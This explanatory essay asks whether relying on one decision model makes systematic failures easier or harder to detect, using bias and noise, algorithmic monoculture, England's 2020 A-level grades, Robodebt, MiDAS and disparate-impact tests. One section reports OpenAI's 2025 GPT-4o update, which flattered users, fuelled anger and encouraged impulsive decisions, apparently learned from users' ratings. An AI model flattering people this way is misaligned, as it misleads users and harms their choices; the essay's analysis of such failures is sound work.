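# Does concentrating decisions in one model make its failures easier or harder to detect?

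## Bias, noise and shared error: what changes when one model replaces many judges

Employers, banks, welfare offices, hospitals and courts make large numbers of decisions about people, such as whom to interview, who gets a loan, which claim to pay and which patient to see first. For most of their history, they divided these cases among many human judges, meaning anyone who decides cases, including recruiters, loan officers and caseworkers. Each judge worked more or less separately from colleagues. A single computer model now makes many of these decisions, or gives a score or recommendation to the person who makes them. Concentration is this shift from many separate judges to reliance on one model.

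Mistakes in decisions are worrying when they are systematic, so that the same sort of applicant, claimant or patient repeatedly gets the wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether concentrating decisions in one model helps or hinders the people who might detect these mistakes, such as auditors, regulators, reporters and lawyers for those affected. Understanding the disagreement requires two ideas about error that psychologists developed for human judges, and a rough account of what "one model" can mean in practice.

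### Bias and noise

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, explains bias and noise using a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter widely around it. In decisions, bias is error that leans the same way on average, and noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases. One of the excerpt's examples of noise is a study of American asylum cases, which are assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Since random assignment gave the two judges broadly similar applicants, most of that gap has to come from the judges.

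The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Take the error of each decision (the decision minus the right answer), call the average error b, and call the standard deviation of the errors around that average σ. Then

mean squared error = b² + σ²

or bias squared plus noise squared. To see why, write each error as b + d, where d is its distance from the average. Its square is b² + 2bd + d². Averaged over all decisions, the middle term vanishes, because the distances d cancel out, and what remains is b² plus the variance. In an interview, Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" and also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

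Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 60. One human judge gives 58 and another gives 64. Their errors are −2 and +4, so the bias is 1, the noise is 3, and the mean squared error is 1 + 9 = 10. A model gives 62 every time it scores the same file, so its bias is 2, its noise is 0, and its mean squared error is 4. By this measure the model is much more accurate than the judges it replaced, but its error is always in the same direction.

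People checking real decisions usually don't know the right score, which is 60 in this example. They can still see that the two judges differ by 6 points, so at least one must be wrong. The model's two scores match, so comparing them reveals no error. Kahneman and his co-authors compare this to looking at the back of a target, where an observer can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye, and so can measure scatter but not bias. An organisation can therefore run what they call a noise audit without knowing the correct answers, by giving the same case to several of its staff and comparing their replies. Executives at one insurance company expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but the audit found a variation of about 55%.

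An institution can also reduce noise by averaging judges' scores. With n judges who err independently, the noise term falls to 9/n while the bias stays the same, so the mean squared error is 1 + 9/n. Averaging three judges gives an error of 4, the same as the model's, and averaging ten gives 1.9. Re-running the noiseless model ten times leaves its error at 4.

The equation averages over all the cases one puts into it, so it can hide opposite biases in different groups. If a model scores every applicant from one region 2 points too high and every applicant from another 2 points too low, the average error is zero when both regions have the same number of applicants. A noise audit finds nothing either, because the model gives the same score whenever someone resubmits a file. The bias shows up only when one calculates the average error for each region separately.

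### Models are noisy too

The model in the example had no noise, like a fixed scoring formula. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same question. They build an answer piece by piece and usually choose each piece with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but answers can still differ because a provider's computers process requests in batches, and the rounding in the arithmetic depends on what else is in the batch.

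The noise in a language model's verdicts depends partly on how the model is run. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested this on a realistic task. Each of 70 requests asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a requirement, and Suzuki sent every request to 14 commercial services five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 services changed at least one verdict. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, gave inconsistent verdicts on 11 of the 70 requests, and GPT-6 Astra, through OpenAI's, on 6. Suzuki also ran a smaller open model on a single machine, with software that removes the effect of batching, and its answers to each request were identical to the last character across all 700 runs.

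When a model gives different verdicts on the same case, the case tends to be a close call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a grading model that changed its verdict on about 3% of items in one test set over five passes. On every one of those items, the model's average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) reports a hiring experiment that ran 191 borderline applications through two models three times each. When the model read the résumé and job advertisement together and decided in one step, the three results disagreed on 2 applications for GPT-5.5 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.7. When two copies of the model first exchanged messages, one acting for the employer and one for the candidate, the counts rose to 28 and 21. Some of the rise comes from the two-agent procedure passing many more borderline applicants. With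 the one-step pass mark lowered to let through a similar number, the one-step counts were 15 and 14. Those are still below the two-agent counts, but chance could explain the difference.

Noise includes inconsistency between equivalent cases as well as identical ones, and small models do badly on equivalent cases. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote up the same qualifications in several styles and found that the two models best at picking the stronger candidate reversed about 30% and 41% of their choices when the style changed. These figures measure instability rather than error, because a reversal can correct a mistake as well as make one. Rewording the instructions also affects judgments, in a wider range of models. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models the same evaluation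 task twice in the same words and then in different words. After subtracting ordinary run-to-run noise, they found that rewording reduced agreement by 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task.

Some of this variation can turn into bias, depending on how an institution uses the model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to rank candidates in groups of four and found that the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. This advantage is noise if the employer's software shuffles the list, but it becomes a small, consistent bias toward candidates whose names come early in the alphabet if the software sorts by surname.

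An institution can reduce run-to-run noise by asking the model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) estimated that, for two older OpenAI models, 11 repetitions were enough, on average, for the majority to match the verdict of 50 repetitions 95% of the time. But the majority answer is the one the model usually gives, so if that answer is wrong, voting makes the error more consistent.

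### Four forms of concentration

The simplest form of concentration is one model inside one institution, such as a bank that replaces forty loan officers with one scoring system. The bank no longer has officers who might disagree about an application, but other banks still decide in their own ways, so a refused applicant can apply elsewhere and an investigator can compare refusals across banks.

A vendor may also sell one model to many institutions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites the hiring-software firm HireVue, which had 700 companies as customers in 2021, including more than 30% of the Fortune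 100. But customer counts can overstate how many institutions share a model, because one vendor may sell several. The software company Workday, which job applicants are suing for discrimination, told a court in November 2026 that more than 11,500 organisations use its products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it added that two different companies had built the three disputed features, with different training data, and that each customer configures them. Workday has an obvious interest in stressing these differences.

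Institutions may also use different models that share components, such as training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular jobs). Bommasani and colleagues widened the definition of monoculture to include these cases. The wider definition is more useful for the question of detection, so monoculture here means that many institutions rely on the same model, or on models that share data or components. How similar the models must be is partly a matter of choice, because, as Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, any claim of excessive agreement depends on an assumption about how much independent models would agree.

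Monoculture matters to an investigator because it can produce correlated errors, which occur when two or more deciders err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 100 of them. If the lenders err independently, about 271 people are refused at least once, and about 270 of those are also approved by another lender, so an investigator could find them by their conflicting decisions. If all three lenders use the same noiseless model with the same cut-off, they refuse the same 100 people. Each lender's error rate is unchanged, but nobody receives conflicting decisions. All 100 have suffered a systemic failure, the term for wrong treatment by every decision-maker available to a person, and their refusals look the same as those of people who should not get a loan.

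In the remaining form, one model both decides and checks. A bank might ask the model that refused an application to review the complaint about the refusal, or to write the test cases for an audit of that same model. Gao and Jiang acknowledge a mild instance in their experiment, where GPT-5.5 screened résumés it had written. They also ran a second model, but do not think this fully removes the problem. Adding models from other companies may help less than it seems to, because the models share components. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that a panel of nine leading models carries about two votes' worth of independent information.

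### Four stages of detection

Detecting a failure involves at least four tasks, and concentration may make one of them easier and another harder. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses a large share of self-employed applicants.

Someone first has to notice a failure, perhaps an applicant who compares outcomes with a friend, or a loan officer who would have approved a file that a colleague turned down.

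Someone then has to work out what caused the refusals. Perhaps the rule penalises irregular income, perhaps the application form has no box for it, or perhaps self-employed borrowers do default more often, in which case some or all of the gap may be justified. If forty officers made the decisions, each may have had a different reason, and they may not know what their own reasons were.

Understanding the failure isn't enough to prove it. A court or regulator wants a particular kind of evidence about a particular defendant, and an investigator who is certain of the cause may be unable to get it.

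The last step is confirming the repair. Retraining forty people takes months, and some will drift back into old habits, whereas the bank can correct a model once for everybody. But noise in language models makes it harder to tell whether the correction worked. Suzuki points out that if answers vary from run to run anyway, one changed answer after a fix is no evidence that the fix did anything, so the tester has to repeat the runs before and after the fix to find out.

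The literature contains two opposed claims about whether concentration helps detection, and they mostly concern different stages. The first is that concentration makes failures easier to attribute and prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that investigators can examine how a model was built and re-run it on altered cases, which they can't do with a person. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, suggest that a whole market using one algorithm "might make it easier to detect" discrimination, because every outcome traces back to a single ranking. The argument depends on access, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that detection could become harder than it is now unless the law makes firms keep the training data and other components and open them to examination.

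The other claim is mainly about whether people notice errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the worry that when one model serves many institutions, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Where an officer or a rival bank would once have approved the self-employed applicant, the applicant now gets three matching refusals and has little reason to suspect any of them.

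## First signs: complaints, appeals and disagreement between judges

People test a decision-maker for systematic failure only after something makes them suspicious. When many people decide similar cases, disagreement between their decisions can raise that suspicion, because it means that somebody is wrong.

### What disagreement reveals

An investigator needs very little to run a noise audit like the insurance company's, which Kahneman describes in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters read the same realistic, routine case, such as a financial firm seeking insurance against fraud, and each put a dollar value on it. The auditors then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two. The median result was about 55%, which is the result for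 premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, since they are $6,000 apart and average $11,000. The company's claims adjusters also differed on identical claims, by a median of 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The executives' guess of 10% was also the median answer when Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries.

In the example with premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, the two underwriters' errors add up to at least $6,000, whatever the right premium is. At least one underwriter is therefore wrong by $3,000 or more, but the audit can't show which.

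The same reasoning works for yes-or-no decisions about real people, provided cases are assigned to judges at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges and another 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, who hear claims at an earlier stage. The grant rates of 5% and 88% mentioned earlier come from this study and belong to two judges in the same Miami building who both decided Colombians' claims. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

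We can calculate a minimum error rate from these figures. Suppose a share g of the Colombian applicants deserved asylum. The error rate of the judge who granted 5% must be at least the difference between g and 5%, and that of the judge who granted 88% at least the difference between 88% and g. Whatever g is, the two error rates add up to at least 83 percentage points, so their average is at least 41.5%. This assumes that both judges saw the same mix of cases and that the law has one right answer to each. The law leaves judges some latitude, which weakens the second assumption, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

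Still, people can overlook disagreement for a long time. As The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* points out, noise shows up only in statistics. A Colombian whom the strict Miami judge turns down sees one refusal and the reasons given for it. The insurance company's executives were in a similar position. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, one of the book's authors recalls that the audit's result took them completely by surprise. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors could measure the asylum gap only because government agencies and other researchers gave them the records. With many judges, then, evidence of error builds up from the start, but it may sit in a database for years before anyone examines it.

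When one consistent model decides every case, there is no disagreement between judges to reveal a problem. If one model had decided every Colombian asylum claim in Miami, a grant rate of 5% or of 88% would have looked like settled policy. Running a language model again on the same cases helps little, because its verdicts vary mostly on close calls, and it tends to repeat its answer when it confidently applies a wrong rule. Somebody has to compare the model's answers with something outside it, such as a payslip, a teacher's opinion, a tribunal's ruling or the previous version of the model. That has taken anywhere from days to years.

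### England's A-level grades, 2020

In March 2020 the UK's governments cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. A-levels, the exams that English students take at 18, largely determine who gets into which university. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked schools to submit a grade for each student and to rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, using each school's past results and its current students' earlier results.

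Ofqual had reason to adjust the schools' grades, which it described three weeks before results day as optimistic by about 12% (*Reflections on the summer symposium*, 2020). Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows that schools proposed an A or A*, the two top grades, for 37.7% of entries. The share in 2019 was 25.2%, and the model brought the 2020 figure down to 27.6%.

Students received their results on 13 August. The same day, Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reported that exam boards had lowered 39.1% of the schools' grades. England had 718,000 entries, so about 280,000 grades were lowered, about 25,000 of them by two grades or more. The Sixth Form Colleges Association had already heard from its principals. Almost half described the calculated grades as "much lower" than the ones they had submitted, and more than a third saw "little or no resemblance" to their college's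 performance in previous years. The second complaint is stronger evidence of a fault in the model. A college might have submitted generous grades, but the model was supposed to carry past performance forward, and principals who knew their past results could see that it hadn't.

The government dropped the calculated grades on 17 August, four days after results day. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm* attributes the reversal to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Students received the higher of their school's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*.

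Nobody stopped the problem before results day because hardly anyone had looked at individual results. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, found that the regulators had checked their models mostly in aggregate, for instance by confirming that gaps between groups of students did not widen. They expected appeals to deal with individual results. The review says the outcry over grades far below teachers' predictions was foreseeable. That seems right, since the exam boards held both sets of grades and could have listed the worst mismatches in advance.

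A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was wrong, though. The schools' grades were too high overall, so many of the students who complained may have expected more than they deserved. On 13 August the public saw that schools and the model had given the same students different grades, much as a noise audit shows judges disagreeing about the same case.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. By the end of that year, the government was sending more than 20,000 debt notifications a week, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The scheme used a simple calculation, not machine learning, but it is relevant here because it replaced many officers' judgments with one rule.

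The rule was income averaging, which *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains in detail. Kyrou was then president of the tribunal that heard the debtors' appeals. The welfare department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. A casual worker might stay on one employer's books all year, earn $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claim benefits only for the fortnights without earnings. The worker correctly declares no income for those fortnights, but averaging assigns $500 to every fortnight, so the worker seems to have hidden $500 in each of the 13.

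Under the earlier system, a compliance officer reviewed the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for more information. Under Robodebt the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch. If the recipient didn't reply, or replied unconvincingly, the department assumed a debt and added a 10% fee.

Several groups noticed the problem early. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out the findings of the government's later Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. In 2014, before the scheme began, an internal departmental analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations. A government lawyer warned the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Sustained public criticism followed in late 2016 and 2017. The commissioner concluded that the scheme's unfairness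 and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have dropped it or drastically revised it. Instead, the government used the media to attack people who complained.

Appeals gave an even clearer signal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged figures could not establish a debt. According to Kyrou, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114, so roughly 79% of these decisions went against the department. However, the first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. A successful appeal set aside only one person's debt, and the next person to appeal had no way of knowing about it.

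The department did know, at least in its legal branch. It didn't appeal to the higher tier, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Officials also reasoned that they could carry on because not every tribunal member had rejected the method, though the disagreement ought to have been a warning. The Royal Commission observed that the 114 favourable decisions had not considered the relevant law, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

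Carney lost his place on the tribunal in September 2017 and published his argument in a journal in 2018. His article, together with another tribunal decision, prompted officials to seek advice from an outside law firm. The firm's draft advice in August 2018 was that averaging was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. The government did not close the scheme until June 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019.

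By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A statement from the government that took office in 2022 puts the number of victims above 500,000 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

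Lawyers, tribunal members and recipients all detected Robodebt's failures during its four years of operation. But recipients and tribunal members each saw only a few cases, and the people who could see the pattern across cases worked for the department.

Michigan had a similar failure a little earlier. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, and for nearly two years used it to accuse claimants of fraud without a person reviewing the findings. The penalty could reach four times the alleged overpayment. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 of these findings and reversed 93%. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over weeks when they had actually earned different amounts. It also reviewed old claims, and the agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Many people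 first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which the company said had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Unlike the earlier failures, this one didn't involve formal decisions about university places or benefits, but a change to one model altered the advice that a very large number of people were getting.

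According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the new version of its model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend it watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside account, also reports that users complained about the model's fawning before the company withdrew it.

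OpenAI tested the update quite thoroughly before release. Its standard evaluations looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, and that group seemed to like it. None of the evaluations tested specifically for sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but managers released it anyway because the test results were positive.

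OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this helped make the model flattering, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The A/B test measured much the same thing, whether users liked the result, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please them. The vague unease of the testers, who were comparing the model with their own idea of how it should behave, turned out to be better evidence.

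### Why some failures surface quickly

Four things may explain why some failures come to light in days and others take years: whether results arrive all at once, whether people have a benchmark to compare them with, whether the burden of proof falls on whoever made the decision, and whether someone sees many complaints together.

| System | Time to withdrawal | How results arrived | Benchmark | Who had to show the error | Who saw many cases |
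|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | 4 days | All on one morning | Schools' grades and past results | Students and schools, on appeal | Schools, colleges, exam boards |
| GPT-4o update | 4 days | Within two days | The previous version | Nobody formally | OpenAI |
| Robodebt | Over 3 years from the online launch | Week by week | Old payslips | The recipient | The department |
| MiDAS | Nearly 2 years | Case by case | Old work records | The claimant | The agency |

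Comparing the four cases can't separate the explanations, because both fast cases had sudden results and a fresh benchmark, and both slow cases had neither. Details within each case are more helpful.

Timing affects whether the public notices failures. Sustained criticism of Robodebt began in late 2016, more than a year after the pilot started, when the scheme was sending over 20,000 letters a week. But the scheme continued for three more years despite the criticism, so a burst of complaints isn't enough to get a system withdrawn.

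When one model makes all the decisions, people can't compare its result with a second judge's, so they need another benchmark that they can obtain. Robodebt recipients could in principle check their debts against payslips, which would show what they had earned in a given fortnight. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes, so some people would have needed payslips more than five years old. Rejected job applicants usually have even less to go on, because they rarely learn how the employer scored anyone else and have no earlier score of their own to compare with the result.

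The burden of proof also distorts the records. When silence counts as an admission, the department records a seemingly valid debt each time a wrongly accused person gives up, so the system looks more accurate than it is. But the burden of proof can't be the whole explanation, because the exam regulators also left it to students and schools to appeal against bad grades, and the A-level model was abandoned before that process had got far. College principals could spot the problem without waiting for anyone to win an appeal because they could see hundreds of their students' results side by side.

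That points to pooling, which has the best support of the four. The 545 Robodebt rulings on averaging amount to about one for every 700 people who wrongly lost money, but anyone able to read them together in 2017 or 2018 would have seen the pattern. However, the department held them. OpenAI also held its users' feedback, yet it acted within days.

The list of four explanations leaves out incentives, which were very different for the two organisations. OpenAI could restore an older version overnight, and a model that irritated its users was bad for business. The Australian government had promised savings from Robodebt, and withdrawing it meant admitting that it had taken money unlawfully. It probably also mattered who was complaining. About 300,000 students took A-levels in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that summer, according to The Canary, and they had schools and parents to speak for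 them. Welfare recipients accused of owing money had fewer allies, and ministers were willing to call them undeserving.

All of this evidence comes from failures that somebody eventually discovered, so the sample is biased. Suppose ten systems fail, complaints expose four within a week and a fifth after five years, and nobody ever notices the other five. In a list of known cases, 80% of failures would have surfaced within a week, when the true figure is 40%. The missing cases are also likely to differ in kind. In all four real cases, people could tell that something had happened to them, such as a low grade, a demand for money or an unusually flattering chatbot. Good candidates get no such sign when a model ranks them too low. The same caution applies to human judges. The insurers had not known that their underwriters were inconsistent, and many other organisations must never have run a noise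 audit.

### Collecting first signs on purpose

An institution that relies on one model can make up for some of the lost disagreement between judges by gathering weak signals in one place. It can start by sorting complaints by the version of the model that made the decision. Otherwise, complaints about a faulty update get mixed up with complaints about earlier versions. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little about what changed.

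Concentrating decisions in one model makes a rise in complaints easier to detect. Suppose a bank's lending model normally draws 20 complaints per 10,000 decisions, but draws 40 in the first 10,000 after an update. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone would typically move the count by about 4 or 5 (the square root of 20), so a jump of 20 deserves an investigation. Now suppose forty loan officers share the same 10,000 decisions, 250 each, and one of them starts making mistakes that double the complaints. That officer's expected count rises from half a complaint to one, which nobody would notice. A jump in complaints doesn't prove that the model got worse, because news coverage can also push complaints up. People can complain about a model only if they know that one was involved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government departments state on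 their websites when they use automated decisions and explain in plain language how the process works.

Another measure to track is how often appeals succeed. *Learning from merits review* (2024), by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, recommends that agencies report this rate to their senior executives every quarter, along with the number of cases that settle or that the applicant withdraws. Settlements matter because, as Kyrou acknowledges, a department can avoid an awkward ruling by settling the case. The success rate is useful for comparing versions of a model or grounds of appeal, but it doesn't estimate the model's overall error rate, because people who appeal are seldom typical. Even one quarterly table of the tribunal's decisions on averaging would have been hard for Robodebt's managers to explain away.

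Somebody outside the institution should also see the figures. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, and the new one's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its caseload and publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. Kyrou would like to think that these rules would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017, but that may be optimistic. According to a postscript in the Ombudsman's report, a tribunal decision in August 2024 cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating debts under another method of assigning income to fortnights. That October the department announced that it would keep reviewing the debts according to its own reading of the law.

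Complaints and appeals both depend on people suspecting an error, so the institution also needs a signal that doesn't. It can have people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answers. The sample can also be used to estimate accuracy, but as a first sign it only has to show where the model and people disagree. If a fault affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A single disagreement won't stand out, however, because people also disagree with each other. Two people should therefore decide some of the same cases, to show how much disagreement is normal. If two loan officers differ on 15% of applications, and the model differs from them on 15% of salaried applicants but 35% of self-employed ones, the bank should next examine the decisions on self-employed applicants.

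The institution should decide beforehand how much disagreement will trigger a review, and who outside the team that runs the model will hear about it. In 2014, Australia's welfare department had its own comparison of debts calculated by averaging income and debts calculated manually, but it went ahead with the scheme anyway.

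## Testing outcomes for unjustified gaps between groups

When complaints or disagreements make an investigator suspect a problem, the next step is to use the records to compare how often different groups get a favourable decision. For the bank that seemed to refuse too many self-employed applicants, the investigator would compare their approval rate with that of salaried applicants. Statisticians developed most of these tests for groups protected by discrimination law, such as those defined by race or sex, but the arithmetic is the same for any group.

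A gap between groups doesn't by itself prove discrimination. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of their group, while disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. Measuring a gap is usually easy, but finding out whether it is unjustified takes more data and argument, and the simplest tests only measure the gap.

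### Impact ratios and significance tests

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

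Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example just passes, but advancing one fewer woman would have lowered the ratio to 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

The impact ratio depends on which outcome one counts. If a benefits office approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which is close to parity. But the office refuses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the second group's refusal rate is five times as high.

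The ratio also takes no account of sample size, so a small employer can fail the four-fifths rule by bad luck. The two-proportion z-test deals with this by comparing the gap with the amount of variation that chance would produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everybody together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

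The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance produces such values 5% of the time when there is no real gap. For the men and women in the example, the gap is 10 points and the standard error is about 7, so z is 1.4 and chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, z would be 4.5, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

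### How controlling for everything can hide discrimination

A significant gap may still have a good explanation. If one group of loan applicants has lower incomes on average, a lender might approve fewer of them without doing anything wrong. Analysts usually check for this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors affects the decision when the others are held constant. They include the applicant's group along with income, credit score and every other recorded factor, then see how much difference the group still makes. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) call this a "kitchen sink" regression in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*.

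*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, describes two opposite ways the method can go wrong. Omitted-variable bias arises when the regression leaves out a relevant variable, such as income in the lending example, so that a justified gap looks like discrimination. Included-variable bias arises when the regression includes a variable that is irrelevant to the purpose of the decision, which can make an unjustified gap disappear.

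The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). From 1955, Duke Power considered employees for promotion only if they had a high school diploma, which excluded a large share of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job, so the rule had an unjustified disparate impact. Jung and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who noted that a regression controlling for diplomas would probably have made the racial gap look smaller. Controlling for diplomas would have meant treating the unfair rule as a legitimate reason for the gap.

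Suppose 60 of 100 White employees and 20 of 100 Black employees have diplomas, and the company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else. It then promotes 30% of White employees and 10% of Black employees, an impact ratio of 0.33. A regression that controls for diplomas would show no racial gap, because White and Black employees with the same diploma status have the same promotion rate, even though the diploma rule caused the whole 20-point difference.

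Included-variable bias matters even more when a model makes the decisions. A human loan officer usually knows or can guess an applicant's race, so a regression that controls for everything else in the file might show that race affected the decision. A model often doesn't receive race as an input. If the analyst controls fully for the inputs it does receive, the regression will correctly show no direct effect of race. But the model could still be giving a lot of weight to something like a diploma, so a clean result is very weak evidence that it has no disparate impact.

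Analysts therefore have to choose which factors to control for, and the choice is often disputed. Jung and colleagues give the example of home ZIP codes, which correlate strongly with race in the United States because of residential segregation, but may also contain legitimate information about a loan. Ayres suggested keeping such factors in the regression while capping their influence at a justifiable level, though that level is hard to determine in practice.

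### Adjusting for risk

Jung and colleagues' solution, risk-adjusted regression, controls only for how strong the case for the decision was. They call this "risk", though it could equally be a borrower's expected repayments or a job applicant's expected productivity. They demonstrate the method on police stops in New York City, where officers who stop a pedestrian may also frisk them (pat down their outer clothes) if they believe the pedestrian has a weapon. The data cover 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. For each stop, the officer recorded the time, place, suspected crime and reasons on a standard form.

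The first step is to estimate each person's risk from everything on record:

R = Pr(W = 1 | X)

W is 1 if the person has a weapon, and X is the information available to the officer before deciding whether to frisk. The analysts trained a model on the frisks among the about one million stops in 2008 and 2009. They used it to estimate the risk for each of the 1.2 million people officers stopped in 2010 and 2011. Including factors that correlate with race does no harm here, because they affect the estimate only as far as they help to predict weapons.

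The second step is a regression of the decision on risk and race alone:

Pr(frisk) = β_group + β_R × R

Each racial group has its own β_group, and β_R measures how much the chance of a frisk rises with risk. The difference between two groups' values, such as β_Black − β_White, measures disparate impact. A difference of 0.15 means that officers frisked Black pedestrians 15 percentage points more often than White pedestrians with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon.

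The three ways of measuring the gap gave very different answers:

| What the comparison controls for | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians, compared with White pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| Every factor recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

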